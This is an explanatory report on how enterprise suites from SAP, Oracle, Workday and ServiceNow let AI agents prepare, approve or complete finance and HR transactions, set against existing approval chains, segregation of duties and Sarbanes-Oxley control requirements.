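# Limits on autonomous AI agents in enterprise finance and HR transactions

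## How finance and HR software authorises a transaction

Large organisations keep their accounts, purchasing, payroll and personnel records in an enterprise suite, a set of linked applications that use the same data. The finance and operations part of a suite is often called ERP (enterprise resource planning). SAP, Oracle and Workday sell the best-known suites, and ServiceNow sells software that carries requests and approvals between departments. All four now also sell AI agents, software that uses a language model to choose and carry out several steps toward a goal, including calls to business systems. An agent can prepare a supplier payment, draft an accounting entry or sort job applicants, and in some cases it can finish the task before anyone has looked at it.

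Vendors, auditors, regulators and, in hiring, the courts disagree about how often a transaction should need sign-off, which is a person's recorded approval before the transaction takes effect. Companies had to decide which transactions need sign-off long before language models existed, and they built those rules into their software. Agents now work within these rules.

### One invoice, from request to payment

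Suppose an office manager at a company that runs Workday wants 20 chairs at $300 each. The manager first submits a requisition, which is a request to buy that doesn't commit the company to the purchase. According to *Workday*, a guide from the hotel operator HHM Hotels, the software sends the requisition to an approver based on its type and creates the purchase order once the approver agrees. Bigger purchases usually need a more senior approver, and some spending above a set amount must be authorised in advance. For example, Mount Holyoke College's *Steps to complete common purchasing tasks in Workday* requires staff to create a spend authorisation before spending more than $2,000 on travel and entertainment.

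The purchase order is the company's promise to the supplier. According to Workday's *Configuring Procure to Pay*, a training chapter for people who set up the software, the order can be issued automatically or by hand. In SAP, the order also records a commitment, which is money set aside but not yet spent. Boston University's *Procurement Process Overview & Financial Elements* (2023) shows that the commitment shrinks and an expense replaces it when the invoice arrives. It also notes that approval may be automatic or require a person.

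When the chairs arrive, someone, often the person who requested them, records the number delivered on a receipt. Workday lets users accept a whole order in one step but warns that this can lead to more wrong quantities. The supplier's invoice then goes to accounts payable, the team that pays suppliers. The software will not save an invoice with a reference number that the same supplier has already used, unless the company has turned this check off.

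Submitting the invoice sets off the three-way match, a comparison of order, receipt and invoice. Oracle's *Two-, Three-, and Four-way Matching* reduces it to three tests, each within whatever tolerance the company allows:

- quantity billed ≤ quantity ordered
- invoice price ≤ purchase order price
- quantity billed ≤ quantity received

A two-way match omits the last test, which suits purchases with nothing to receive. A four-way match adds an inspection, so that the company pays only for goods it has accepted. Tolerances can apply to both individual lines and the whole invoice. In an example from Workday's *Matching*, a company allows a difference of $5 on each line and $10 in total. If six lines are each off by $3, every line passes but the invoice fails because the differences add up to $18.

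Suppose only 18 chairs came and the supplier billed for 20. The invoice fails the third test and goes no further. A clerk might ask the supplier for a credit, wait for the two missing chairs and record them, or request an override. Override requests typically go to the head of accounts payable operations or a financial manager, according to Workday, and the company can set up a list of reasons for users to choose from. Once the exception clears, the invoice passes through any remaining approvals and the expense posts to the general ledger, the master record of the accounts. When the payment is due, Workday sends it out in a batch called a "settlement run".

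If all 20 chairs had arrived at the right price, the company could have set the software to pay the invoice without anyone reading it. The last human judgement would then have been confirming that the chairs had arrived, and the one before that would have been a manager's approval of the request some weeks earlier.

Each step depends on permissions. A user's roles determine which tasks they can open. The main roles in the University of Richmond's *Procure to Pay FAQs* include procurement specialists and cost centre managers, who are typically responsible for a department's budget. Approval chains determine who must agree, and Workday can send an invoice up through the approver's own line of management. An audit log records which account did what, and when. But the software enforces only what somebody has configured. In the Research Foundation for SUNY's *Two, Three, and Four Way Matching*,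 the default is a two-way match, and a buyer who wants the receipt checked must set that on each order. Workday does not match invoices for a company that has no set of match rules.

### Keeping duties apart

These checks lose most of their value if one person controls enough of them. Segregation of duties is the rule that no one person may both carry out and approve a transaction, or both make and conceal one. The textbook violation is an employee who can both create suppliers and pay them. That employee can add a shell company, give it their own bank account, enter an invoice for consulting and release the money. Each log entry looks like ordinary work, and the software has nothing to compare the invoice with, because consulting involves no delivery of goods and there may be no purchase order.

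To make this fraud harder, companies give one team control of the supplier list and another control of payments. Two people can still commit it by working together. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, and *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing those companies' controls, lists collusion and management override as ways around them. A small office may not have enough people to split the work, so someone else has to review it afterwards instead.

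Some conflicts are harder to spot. Workday has a setting that lets users correct the unit price on a purchase order when it doesn't match the invoice, and Workday reruns the match whenever the order changes. But unless the amendment itself needs approval, someone who can both process the invoice and amend the order can raise the order price to match an overcharge without requesting an override.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley requires

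The law also governs these arrangements at companies listed in the United States. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 7241*) requires the chief executive and the chief finance officer to certify, for every annual and quarterly report, that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They must also take responsibility for the controls behind the numbers. Section 404 (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 7262*) requires management to assess those controls every year and publish the result. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also attest to that assessment.

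The relevant controls are known as internal control over financial reporting, and they give reasonable assurance that published accounts are reliable. The PCAOB definition covers keeping accurate records, preventing or promptly detecting unauthorised use of the company's assets, and ensuring that money moves "only in accordance with authorizations of management and directors". It does not require a person to approve each transaction, so a manager can authorise either a single payment or a rule for software to apply, such as paying any invoice that matches to within $10.

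A material weakness is a control failure that could reasonably let a misstatement large enough to matter to investors go undetected. A company with a single material weakness cannot call its controls effective, even if its accounts turn out to be right. The PCAOB standard requires the auditor to test a control directly, because an absence of errors does not prove that the control works. If a company's agent had posted invoices for a year without a visible mistake, the company would still need evidence about the controls around the agent.

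Poor segregation of duties is among the most common problems. *Your 2026 Audit Committee Agenda* (Ervine, 2026) cites an analysis of 2024 figures by the firm Ideagen, which found poor segregation in 60 to 65 per cent of adverse management assessments and problems with accounting staff in 73 to 79 per cent. Ervine also quotes the consultancy Protiviti, which warns that AI-related layoffs, which leave fewer people to split a task between, may weaken segregation further.

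In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, proposed to limit auditor attestation to companies that have filed public reports for at least five years and have a public float (the market value of shares in outside hands) of at least $2 billion. Perry, Walsh and Zepralka (2026), in *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations*, report that about 60 per cent of the companies now subject to attestation would no longer need it. Management would still have to assess the company's controls, including those over agents, but without the outside check that the SEC acknowledged makes such assessments more reliable.

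### A job application

Section 404 covers only internal controls over financial reporting. Companies also have internal controls over operations and compliance with the law, as the PCAOB's *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* explains, but Section 404 applies to these only if they also affect the accounts. It therefore covers payroll but mostly not the choice of whom to interview.

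To start a hire, a manager requests a position and somebody approves the cost, much as with a purchase. Applicants then fill in a form. The software may reject those who fail a fixed question, such as whether they hold a required licence, and may score or rank the rest. A recruiter chooses whom to take forward, interviewers give their views, and the hiring manager picks a candidate. The offer usually goes through an approval chain because it commits the company to a salary, and an acceptance creates the personnel record that payroll uses. A rejection commits no money and usually needs no second person's agreement, and there is no equivalent of the three-way match to stop a wrong one.

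Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that leads to those rejections can be unlawful if it screens out a protected group at a markedly higher rate, even without proof that anyone intended it to. An employer can defend the practice by showing that the job justifies it. The doctrine is central to *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over Workday's screening software.

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems by their use, without requiring evidence that they have caused harm. Its high-risk category, which carries the strictest duties short of a ban, includes systems used in recruitment and personnel management.

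### From fixed rules to agents

Much of the process from requisition to payment was automated before language models existed. The software runs the match when someone submits an invoice, a scheduled job can turn approved requisitions into purchase orders, and the settlement run pays invoices in batches. Many companies also use bots, which are scripts that log in to a system and work through its screens as a clerk would. In each case, a person wrote the rule beforehand, and the same input gives the same result.

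Because of that regularity, the PCAOB standard lets auditors test a fully automated control once and treat the result as a baseline. In later years, they may conclude that the control remains effective without repeating the test if they can verify that it has not changed, and if the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work. The method works best with purchased software whose code the customer cannot alter. Even then, the result depends on the data the program uses. A program that calculates interest, for example, needs a correct table of rates.

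The first difference between an agent and a bot is the input each can take. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) uses the example of a three-way match, in which an agent compares documents in several formats, following business rules given to it as instructions. In a larger arrangement, one agent assigns other agents to do the matching, research discrepancies and message the supplier. It then routes the resolved case for final approval.

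In the example of the two missing chairs, a matching rule can only detect that 20 is more than 18. An agent could read the delivery note, find an email in which the supplier promises the other two chairs for Thursday, and conclude that the company should wait. It could also ask for a credit, draft an override request or, with the right permissions, amend the order. The agent chooses each step based on the result of the last, rather than following a sequence written in advance.

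An AI agent may also treat identical invoices differently, because a language model builds its answer piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from the more likely candidates. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), guidance from the body behind a widely used internal control framework, contrasts this probabilistic reasoning with the static logic of bots. The vendor may also update the model, and the company may reword the agent's instructions. To rely on a baseline, an auditor must establish that a control has not changed since the last test, and would have trouble doing so for a control that an agent performs.

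How much this matters depends on which task the agent does. If it reads a scanned invoice and fills in the form, the software still runs its existing match on the entries and will catch a wrong quantity. If it clears exceptions, it does work that the rules had left to a person.

### Three levels of agent action

An agent can recommend, act after approval or act alone.

| Level | Invoice for 20 chairs, 18 delivered | Job application |
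|---|---|---|
| Recommend | The agent proposes asking for a $600 credit; a clerk decides and does the work | The agent scores the application; a recruiter decides and does the work |
| Act after approval | The agent prepares the credit request and sends it once a person approves | The agent prepares a rejection or an invitation and sends it once a recruiter approves |
| Act alone | The agent settles the mismatch and posts the invoice, with no approval of that transaction | The agent rejects or advances the applicant, with no approval of that decision |

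The levels apply to individual actions, so the same agent can file a receipt alone but need approval for an override. Even when an agent acts alone, the match still runs, the amount limit still applies, and someone may review a sample afterwards. Companies can combine levels by setting a confidence threshold. The software posts the agent's output automatically if the confidence score is above the threshold and sends the case to a person if it is below.

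Hiring scores are harder to classify as recommendations or decisions. A recruiter who receives 900 applications and opens only the 50 that an agent ranked highest has rejected the other 850 based on the agent's recommendation.

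## What SAP, Oracle, Workday and ServiceNow let agents complete

A vendor decides what its agents can do, and the customer usually decides how much of that needs sign-off. One company might let an agent only draft journals, while another lets the same agent post them. The vendors also describe their agents loosely. An agent that "automates" a task might finish it or only prepare it for somebody else, and the vendor does not always state which.

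### Who sets the level

Oracle gives customers the most explicit choice. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in March that Oracle's agents could either make recommendations for users to approve or carry out certain actions automatically. Chris Leone, who runs applications development at Oracle, said customers could "turn the dial up" for more automation.

Oracle extended the idea in September with Fusion Claw, which runs agents on longer tasks such as reconciling accounting entries or revising staffing plans. In *Oracle expands AI agent features with Fusion Claw*, Gillin (2026) reports that customers set objectives, permissions, risk thresholds and approval requirements in what Oracle calls an Enterprise Operating Envelope. They can have an employee review the agent's plan or let the software carry it out within the authority they have delegated. Natalia Rachelson, a senior vice president at Oracle,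 told Gillin that "any task can be in full auto mode", though she expects customers to start with more human review.

Reviewing a plan is a looser check than approving each transaction. A manager who approves a revised staffing plan may approve dozens of shift changes at once, and the agent can reopen the plan on its own if an employee calls in sick. Oracle does keep the language model away from the records by having it reason in an isolated environment and leaving the calculations and updates to conventional software. When the task ends, Claw produces an "Outcome Receipt" that lists the policies applied, the decisions made and the transactions performed. A reviewer can use the receipt to find a mistake, but only after the transaction has taken effect.

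Customers can also build their own agents in Oracle's AI Agent Studio. When Oracle expanded the tool in July, it listed approvals among the parts builders can use (Oracle, 2026). Futurum Group's *Will Oracle's Fusion-Native Approach Solve Agentic AI Governance?* lists human approval, audit and replay among the tool's strengths. Neither source describes requiring an approval step in every agent, so an agent's level of autonomy depends on whoever designs it.

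According to the July edition of the *Workday AI* guide (Workday, 2026), an administrator must register an agent, turn on each of its skills, choose which groups of users may use them, and activate the agent before it can do anything. A skill can run in delegate mode, in which the agent acts for a particular user with that user's permissions, or in ambient mode, in which it acts as itself, usually on a schedule or when an event triggers it.

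The modes determine whose permissions apply, but not whether anyone must approve the result. A delegate-mode agent might make a change as soon as its user asks, while an ambient agent might prepare a change overnight and leave it in a manager's queue for approval.

SAP publishes less about settings. In the *SAP Sapphire 2026 Innovation News Guide*, SAP (2026) describes "assistants" that each coordinate several agents under the Joule brand. It promises that the finance assistants will follow customers' policies, but does not specify which approvals are on by default.

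The person configuring a ServiceNow agent can make it supervised, so that it waits for someone to approve its action, or autonomous, so that it acts without waiting. But the ledger and payroll are usually in another vendor's software, so an autonomous agent handling a laptop request or a change of address may still need approval in the system that keeps the record.

### Journals and accruals

A journal is an entry that moves an amount between accounts. It affects the company's figures only once a person or software posts it to the general ledger. An accrual is a journal for a cost that the company has incurred but not yet been invoiced for, such as December's electricity. Accountants must estimate many accruals, and they do much of this work during the close, the days after a period ends when they complete the books.

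SAP sells an Accounting Accruals Agent that automates the preparation of journal entries, according to *Joule Agents*, SAP's catalogue of its agents. The prepared entries still need posting, and the catalogue does not specify who posts them.

SAP describes its Financial Closing Assistant as coordinating agents across posting, accruals, journal validation, error resolution and intercompany reconciliation, which means making sure that two companies in the same group agree on what they owe each other. SAP says the agents "automate postings" and resolve discrepancies as they arise. This is the clearest description from any of the vendors of agents posting journals to the ledger, but SAP does not state whether an accountant approves each entry first. At a company that already sends journals through an approval chain, automated posting might mean only that approved entries post without another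 manual step. SAP planned to make the assistant generally available in the second quarter of 2026.

Oracle first released its Ledger Agent in 26B, the second of its four quarterly updates for 2026. According to Oracle's *Ledger Agent for Agentic AI-Powered General Ledger Experience*, accountants can ask the agent about balances and variances in plain English and give it standing instructions to look for problems. One ready-made instruction looks for manual journals posted without approval. The agent explains what it finds and suggests next steps, and accountants can open the ordinary journal screens from the same page. Oracle does not describe the agent posting anything itself, so in this release it only recommends. Users need an administrator to give them a particular role before they can open it.

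Since then, Oracle has gone within two quarterly updates from an agent that answers questions about the ledger to one that can carry out some of the work. Oracle's customer discussion board *Ledger Agent* advertised a session in July on how the agent had "become the Ledger Agentic App", and its *GL Agent* board shows the app running on Fusion Claw by release 26D. CBINEWS's *Oracle 推进 Fusion Applications 的成果驱动型 AI 发展* (2026), a Chinese-language report on Oracle's October announcements, says the Claw version works through huge numbers of journal entries to investigate anomalies, then applies fixed calculations to analysis and execution that the company has approved and authorised.

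Workday's Accounting Agent reconciles accounts, tests controls and looks for variances. In its list of agents, Workday says this leaves accountants "only the exceptions" to review. Workday's sales sheet *Meet Accounting Agent* (2026) also says the agent will leave judgement to accountants. The sheet's sample screen shows all 104 of a company's ledgers closed and reconciled and every anomaly resolved, but it doesn't show whether the agent or an accountant resolved them. Workday's July guide has set-up chapters for its audit and payroll agents but none for the Accounting Agent.

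Workday's Financial Audit Agent collects the documents that an external auditor asks for, such as the invoice, payment record and contract behind a purchase. In Workday's example, an accountant types in the auditor's request, confirms the types of document the agent has chosen, reviews the documents it finds and downloads the package. If the agent misreads the request, it could supply the wrong documents, but it cannot change any figures because it has read-only access to financial data.

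### Supplier invoices

Oracle has documented its Payables Agent in more detail than the other vendors have their agents. Suppose the supplier of the 20 chairs emails its invoice as a PDF. According to Oracle's *Payables Agent for Invoice Ingestion, Compliance, and Control*, the agent reads the file and fills in details that suppliers don't normally provide, such as the account to charge. It follows rules that staff write in ordinary language and the software converts into system rules. These rules can only fill empty fields, not overwrite existing values.

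As soon as the invoice is in the system, the software checks it for anomalies. If it finds one, the invoice stops until a user cancels it, corrects it or overrides the warning. Otherwise, the invoice continues through validation and towards payment without anyone having looked at it.

Each customer determines which invoices count as clean. Oracle supplies a set of predefined anomalies, but the software checks only for those the company has enabled, and users can adjust the criteria by typing instructions. Anyone with the privilege to manage these settings therefore influences how many invoices a person sees. A company that enabled few checks would have a high rate of untouched invoices, so the rate would be a poor measure of the agent's accuracy.

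As Oracle describes it, its invoice agent also stops short of making the payment. Oracle says in a press release about its finance agents that the agent matches invoices to orders and receipts, creates the accounting, runs tax, policy and fraud checks, and then routes the invoice "for approval and payment". An Oracle product demonstration also ends with routing for final approval. Whether that approval involves a person depends on the customer's rules.

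Oracle has contradicted itself about who can use the Payables Agent. An Oracle blog post on release 26B describes the agent as "generally available", along with the Ledger, Expenses and Payments Agents. But the product documentation lists it under "controlled availability", and customers must file a service request and enter a promotional code to turn it on. In May 2026 a customer asked about the discrepancy in a post on Oracle's forum, *Payables Agent* (2026), which quotes one Oracle document that limits the agent to selected customers in an early adoption programme and another that tells users where to find it in the menu. The documentation is the better guide to what a company could do, and it indicates that a 26B customer could use the agent only if Oracle agreed.

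SAP says its Invoicing Assistant, which it planned to release in June 2026, can "take on the heavy lifting of accounts payable". This description could cover anything from typing in invoice numbers to clearing invoices for payment.

The Receiving Assistant, planned for September, may matter more for invoices. It automatically creates goods receipts, along with service entry sheets, which record that a supplier has done a piece of work. In the chair purchase, the receipt could be the last human check before payment. If an agent creates it and nobody counts the chairs, the three-way match will compare three documents that no one at the company has checked against the delivery. SAP says the assistant also guides users through quality tracking and returns, so SAP expects people to be involved, but it doesn't specify whether someone must confirm each receipt.

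Workday's Procurement Agent mostly stops transactions, comparing each one with the contract terms to block overcharges. Workday does not state whether a person must agree before a block takes effect. If not, the agent is acting alone, although a mistaken block would probably lead to a late payment and an annoyed supplier. A payment released by mistake is harder to reverse because the money has left the company.

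### Payment release

The clearest limit in any of these products is on payments. According to Oracle's *Payments Agent for Payment Options, Offers, and Execution*, a user must check and confirm every recommendation, offer or schedule the agent drafts before the agent puts it into effect. Oracle mentions no setting that removes this confirmation.

The agent consists of three assistants. One compares ways of paying, another manages offers to suppliers, and another schedules and monitors payment runs. Much of their work concerns dynamic discounting, in which a supplier accepts less money in return for getting it sooner. Suppose a company owes $10,000 in 60 days and the supplier would take 2 per cent off for payment today. The company saves $200 but gives up what it could have earned on the remaining $9,800. At 5 per cent a year, that comes to

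$9,800 × 0.05 × 60/365 ≈ $81

so paying early is worth about $119. The agent does this kind of calculation across many invoices and compares the result with the benefits of paying by virtual credit card, which can bring a rebate and more time to pay. It can then draft an offer to the supplier. A user reviews the offer and sends it, and if the supplier accepts, the software updates the amount due and the invoice can join a later payment run.

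The quality of the result depends on the rates and terms the assistant uses. Customers can upload documents that set out their own discount and card programmes. If they don't, the assistant uses system defaults, and the user confirming the recommendation may see a precise figure calculated from assumptions their company didn't set.

Oracle's marketing again suggests more autonomy than its documentation does. Oracle's 26B blog post says the agent can "calculate and execute the highest-return options", which sounds as if it moves money on its own judgement. Under the confirmation rule, it executes them only after a user agrees. However, the agent lets users schedule whole payment runs from templates, so a person might confirm a run without looking at each payment in it.

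The link to the Payments Agent appears in the menu by default in release 26B, and the older payment screens still work. Before people can use the agent, an administrator must give them a payment specialist's role and access to the chat function, and some customers also need Oracle to enable other components. Oracle plans to move towards "autonomous payment operations", according to a notice from the user group Quest Oracle Community for a session led by Oracle staff.

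SAP's closest equivalents deal with a company's cash position. According to SAP, its Cash Management Agent analyses bank statements, forecasts shortages and suggests improvements. The newer Cash and Treasury Assistant includes "automated liquidity allocation", which might involve moving money between the company's own accounts. SAP planned to offer it to early adopters in the second quarter of 2026. Workday lists no agent for releasing supplier payments, which leaves that job to the settlement run.

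### Purchase approval

Agents are busy on both sides of a purchase approval, but the vendors' descriptions leave the approval itself with the existing chain.

Before a purchase request reaches a manager, SAP's Requisition Assistant directs the employee to the correct purchasing channel, fills in fields and suggests other items or suppliers that would comply with company policy. The Buying Assistant, for professional buyers, recommends suppliers and "automates order consolidation", which means combining purchases to get a better price. SAP planned to release both in September 2026. An updated version of its purchasing software, SAP Ariba Buying, was already generally available in the spring. Its agents guide users through purchases, and the resulting transactions go through built-in approvals.

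Oracle's Procurement Spend application, which runs on Fusion Claw, searches spending, supplier agreements and purchasing data for purchases that employees have already made outside the company's contracts. It then estimates what the company could save and proposes corrections for a team to review and approve, according to CBINEWS. Workday's Procurement Agent checks charges and steers buyers to approved suppliers.

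So a manager still has to approve the purchase of the 20 chairs, at least in these products. The request may look different because an agent chose the supplier and completed the form, and the manager may assume that someone in purchasing did so. Oracle also claims that any task can run automatically, so a customer might delegate some approvals to Fusion Claw.

### Expenses

The vendors let agents complete more of the process for employee expenses than for any other transaction. Expense claims are numerous and usually small, and the company can often check a receipt against a charge on its own card.

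With Oracle's Expenses Agent, an employee pays for a taxi and forwards the receipt by email. According to Oracle, the agent extracts the details, matches them to the card transaction, checks the claim against company policy and triggers the reimbursement. It also helps with exceptions and keeps the employee informed. The employee doesn't have to open the expenses system. Oracle lists the agent as generally available in release 26B and suggests that customers adopt receipt forwarding first.

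It is unclear whether the employee's manager still approves the claim, because "trigger reimbursement" could mean that the agent orders the payment or that it submits a finished claim to the usual approvers. The employee also vouches for less than when they filled in and submitted the form themselves, since they may forward a receipt without seeing how the agent classified it.

SAP divides expense reporting between two agents. The Receipt Analysis Agent turns receipts into complete expense entries, using past claims and other clues to guess missing details such as the location or type of expense. The Expense Report Validation Agent finds missing information and, SAP says, helps to "complete and submit" the report. Submitting a report starts the approval process, so as SAP describes it, the agent stops before the report is approved and paid.

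Workday has two agents that handle employee expenses. The Travel Agent books trips within company policy, drafts expense reports from receipts, checks them for duplicates and policy violations, and then settles the reimbursement through Workday Payroll. Employees can ask the general-purpose Self-Service Agent to create or submit an expense. Workday does not say who, if anyone, approves a claim that passes the Travel Agent's check.

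### Payroll and personnel changes

Workday's Self-Service Agent can now make many changes to an employee's records through a chat window. In release notes running to 13 November 2026, Workday (2026) lists the agent's tools, including those for adding and removing a bank account, updating payment elections (the instructions for where to send an employee's pay), changing personal information, adding or deleting a dependant, requesting leave and swapping shifts. Managers get other tools, including one that creates a job requisition.

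These tools carry very different risks. If the agent books the wrong day off, the employee will probably notice and change it, but if it enters the wrong bank account, the next salary may go to a stranger. It is unclear from the notes whether the agent must show the employee the final details and get confirmation before saving them. An employee who types "send my pay to my new account" has approved the change, but not the specific account number the agent enters.

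Since September, administrators have been able to disable the Self-Service Agent's tools one at a time, which is the most precise limit Workday offers on what the agent may do. A cautious company could keep the tools for leave requests and disable those for bank accounts.

The Workday Payroll Agent mostly provides information to payroll staff. It retrieves pay data, finds missing or outdated records, and works out how a change in the minimum wage would affect the company in US states and Canadian provinces. One skill also "performs actions for users, involving human intervention when necessary". Workday doesn't define "when necessary" in its overview of the agent, but it tells users to check results against the original data before acting on them.

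In October, Workday announced that agents would also work as "autopilots" in hiring, payroll, accounting and compliance. According to *Workday Launches AI Agent Deluge, Acquires Agentic Identity Startup* (Whiting, 2026), they handle routine work continuously in the background and follow the company's policies, permissions and approvals. If an autopilot stops at every approval a company already requires, it could complete very little or a great deal on its own, depending on how many approvals there are.

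Oracle's Payroll Activity Workspace compares pay, balances and costs with earlier periods, identifies significant differences and drafts follow-up actions for someone to review and approve, CBINEWS reports. Oracle allows its agents more autonomy in scheduling. The agents that SiliconANGLE covered in March could recommend which absences and schedules a manager should approve. In September, Gillin described one that could assess qualifications, availability, labour rules and cost, then change the schedule itself if the customer had authorised it to do so.

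SAP's Payroll Agent explains employees' earnings to them and "resolves payroll issues using time and pay data". Explaining a deduction would resolve some issues, but others would require correcting an employee's pay, and SAP does not distinguish between the two.

### Candidate screening

Workday says its Talent Acquisition Agent finds and grades candidates, schedules interviews, prepares interviewers and reconsiders past applicants, "leaving the hiring decision to recruiters". The agent also monitors each job's applicant queue and gives recruiters information about applicants' qualifications. Whiting reports that it was available only to early adopters as of October 2026.

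Under the three levels, the grade is a recommendation and scheduling an interview is an action. Workday does not say whether a recruiter must choose the candidates before the agent contacts them, or what happens to applicants with low grades, who may drop out of consideration well before the hiring decision.

Oracle's catalogue of AI features includes a Hiring Workspace for Store Managers, which ranks the top candidates, automates interview scheduling and flags stalled vacancies. It is meant to free managers from administrative work. Oracle does not state whether the manager has to approve the shortlist before the software schedules interviews, and a busy manager might simply interview whomever it schedules.

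SAP's catalogue lists five HR agents, which deal with performance reviews, policy questions, workforce trends, career development and payroll. None of them screens applicants.

### The transactions compared

None of the three suite vendors gives a figure for how many transactions customers let these products' agents finish alone. Workday processed more than 1.4 trillion transactions last year, according to Whiting, but that total does not separate agents from people or from ordinary automation. Oracle gave Gillin no evidence of how the Fusion Claw applications perform in production. The vendors' published material shows what customers could permit agents to do, but not how many customers have permitted it.

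In the table covering the three suites, "Unstated" means that the vendor's description does not make clear whether a person must approve the action. For any Oracle application that runs on Fusion Claw, the customer can either review the plan or let the agent act alone.

| Transaction | SAP | Oracle | Workday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals and accruals | Accounting Accruals Agent prepares entries; Financial Closing Assistant automates postings (planned for Q2 2026). Approval unstated | Ledger Agent (26B): recommends. Its successor runs on Fusion Claw (26D) | Accounting Agent reconciles and reports exceptions; posting unstated. Financial Audit Agent: read-only |
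| Supplier invoices | Invoicing Assistant (planned for June 2026) and Receiving Assistant (planned for September 2026). Approval unstated | Payables Agent (26B, on request): acts alone on clean invoices as far as validation; a person must clear flagged ones | Procurement Agent blocks overcharges. Approval unstated |
| Payment release | Cash Management Agent: recommends | Payments Agent (26B): acts after approval | No agent listed |
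| Purchase approval | Requisition Assistant (planned for September 2026): recommends | Procurement Spend (Fusion Claw): proposes corrections for approval | Procurement Agent: steers buyers to approved suppliers |
| Expenses | Expense Report Validation Agent completes and submits reports. Employee's confirmation unstated | Expenses Agent (26B) checks claims and triggers reimbursement. Manager's approval unstated | Travel Agent drafts reports and settles reimbursement. Approval unstated |
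| Payroll and personnel changes | Payroll Agent explains pay and resolves issues. Approval unstated | Payroll Activity Workspace (Fusion Claw): drafts actions for approval | Self-Service Agent changes bank details, dependants and leave; confirmation unstated. Payroll Agent mostly recommends |
| Candidate screening | No agent listed | Hiring Workspace ranks candidates and schedules interviews. Approval of the shortlist unstated | Talent Acquisition Agent (early adopters): recommends through grades and schedules interviews. Approval of invitations unstated |

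## The case for relying on existing permissions and approvals

Companies have never been able to check the reasoning of everyone who processes their invoices, so they limit what those people can do. A clerk can enter an invoice but can't change the amount above which it needs approval, and a large payment needs a senior employee's approval however sure the clerk is. SAP and Workday argue that the same arrangement can govern agents. If an agent runs inside their software and is subject to the same permissions, approval chains and logging as an employee, a company can let it do more without building a second set of controls.

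The argument doesn't require the agent to be reliable. A language model may misread an invoice or choose a strange way to clear it, but to change the accounts it has to submit a specific request to the suite, such as amending an order or posting an entry, and the suite applies fixed rules to that request. If purchases above $10,000 need a director's approval, an agent's request for $12,000 waits for the director whether the agent reasoned well or badly.

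Separate controls could also create problems. Suppose a company kept its agents' spending limits in another product and later lowered the limit in the suite from $10,000 to $5,000. If nobody updated the other product, an employee would need approval for an $8,000 purchase, but an agent might not. Auditors would also have two sets of rules to test.

Extra sign-offs also take time. Routine personnel actions in the US government can take 22 to 45 days, according to Workday figures in ERP Today's *Workday Is Testing How Much Enterprise AI Should Be Allowed to Do*. Workday expects to release an agent for this work in 2027 that could reportedly cut processing times by up to 60 per cent, which would mean 9 to 18 days at best. Adding an approval step for everything the agent did would reduce that saving.

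### How SAP limits and logs an agent

In a June compliance brief, SAP (2026) sets out three principles for governing its Joule agents. Each agent has its own identity, an agent acting for a user gets at most a subset of that user's permissions, and agents carry out transactions inside the workflows that already govern employees. SAP describes human oversight as part of these existing mechanisms, "not added as a separate layer".

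Suppose a clerk asks an agent to sort out the invoice for 20 chairs when only 18 arrived. The agent can read the order and the receipt if the clerk can. If it tries to change the order and the clerk isn't allowed to, the system blocks the change. If it requests an override, the request goes to the manager who would have received the clerk's. SAP says the system itself enforces these limits, so they should hold even if the agent ignores its written instructions.

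The audit trail answers four questions:

- Who acted?
- What were they authorised to do?
- What did they actually do?
- On whose behalf did they act?

For the refused amendment, the log would include the agent's identity, its permissions at that moment, the blocked attempt and the clerk who had delegated the task. Because roles change, an auditor reviewing a June payment in January needs to know what the agent was permitted to do in June. Logging blocked attempts also helps, since an agent that keeps trying to amend orders probably has bad instructions.

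This is a better record than many companies have of their bots, which may work through a shared account. But the four questions don't cover why the agent acted. A manager can ask a clerk why they requested a credit rather than wait for the missing chairs. To find out why an agent did so, the company needs to have kept the documents the agent read and the text it produced. Workday provides a data source for agents' inputs and outputs but says it covers only the past 30 days, so a company would probably have to save its own copies to explain an older transaction.

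SAP's limit on permissions applies only when an agent acts on behalf of a user. SAP sets out no equivalent limit for an agent that isn't acting for a particular user. Existing approvals also do not fully determine how closely people supervise an agent. SAP uses an ethics assessment to choose among three oversight models for each deployment (human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command).

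### Workday's two checks

Workday gives each agent up to two accounts of its own, called agent system users, one for delegate mode and one for ambient mode. Workday creates the accounts when an administrator enables the agent's skills, but they stay switched off until the administrator activates the agent.

When an employee asks a delegate-mode agent to use a skill, Workday first checks whether the employee belongs to a group that may use it. Workday then checks whether the employee has permission for the tools the skill needs, which are the connections the agent uses to read or change Workday's records. This second check covers individual fields, as it would if the employee were working without an agent. If both checks pass, the tool runs. The log lists the agent as the user who made the change and the employee as the person it acted for.

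Workday illustrates the first check with a recruiting agent that creates job requisitions, and the second with two calls by its Self-Service Agent. In both calls, the company has made the agent available to "Employee as Self", the group that lets employees manage their own records.

| Agent | May the employee use the skill? | May the employee use the tool? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Service Agent | Yes | Yes: the tool is open to Employee as Self | Succeeds |
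| Self-Service Agent | Yes | No: the tool is open only to managers | Fails |
| Recruiting agent | No: the skill is open only to recruiters | Yes | Fails |

In the second case, the employee can talk to the agent but can't use it to do a manager's job. A manager who is also in the employee group would pass both checks, because the two groups don't have to be identical. The third case better supports the vendors' argument. The employee has permission to create a requisition but can't ask the agent to do it, which shows that a company can give an agent narrower powers than the person using it has.

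Workday's Financial Audit Agent is a partial exception. It collects supporting documents without checking whether the user may see them, and Workday applies the user's permissions only when they try to view the results. The user shouldn't see anything new, but the agent has still handled documents the user could not have opened.

The comparison with an employee fits ambient mode less well. There are no user permissions to check, so Workday checks only the agent's own. An administrator has to add the agent's security group to the policy for each type of data or process it needs. Workday recommends granting as little access as possible, and it doesn't make every connection available to ambient agents. Within those limits, the administrator has to decide from scratch what the agent should be able to do. If they grant too much access, later permission checks will allow the agent to use it.

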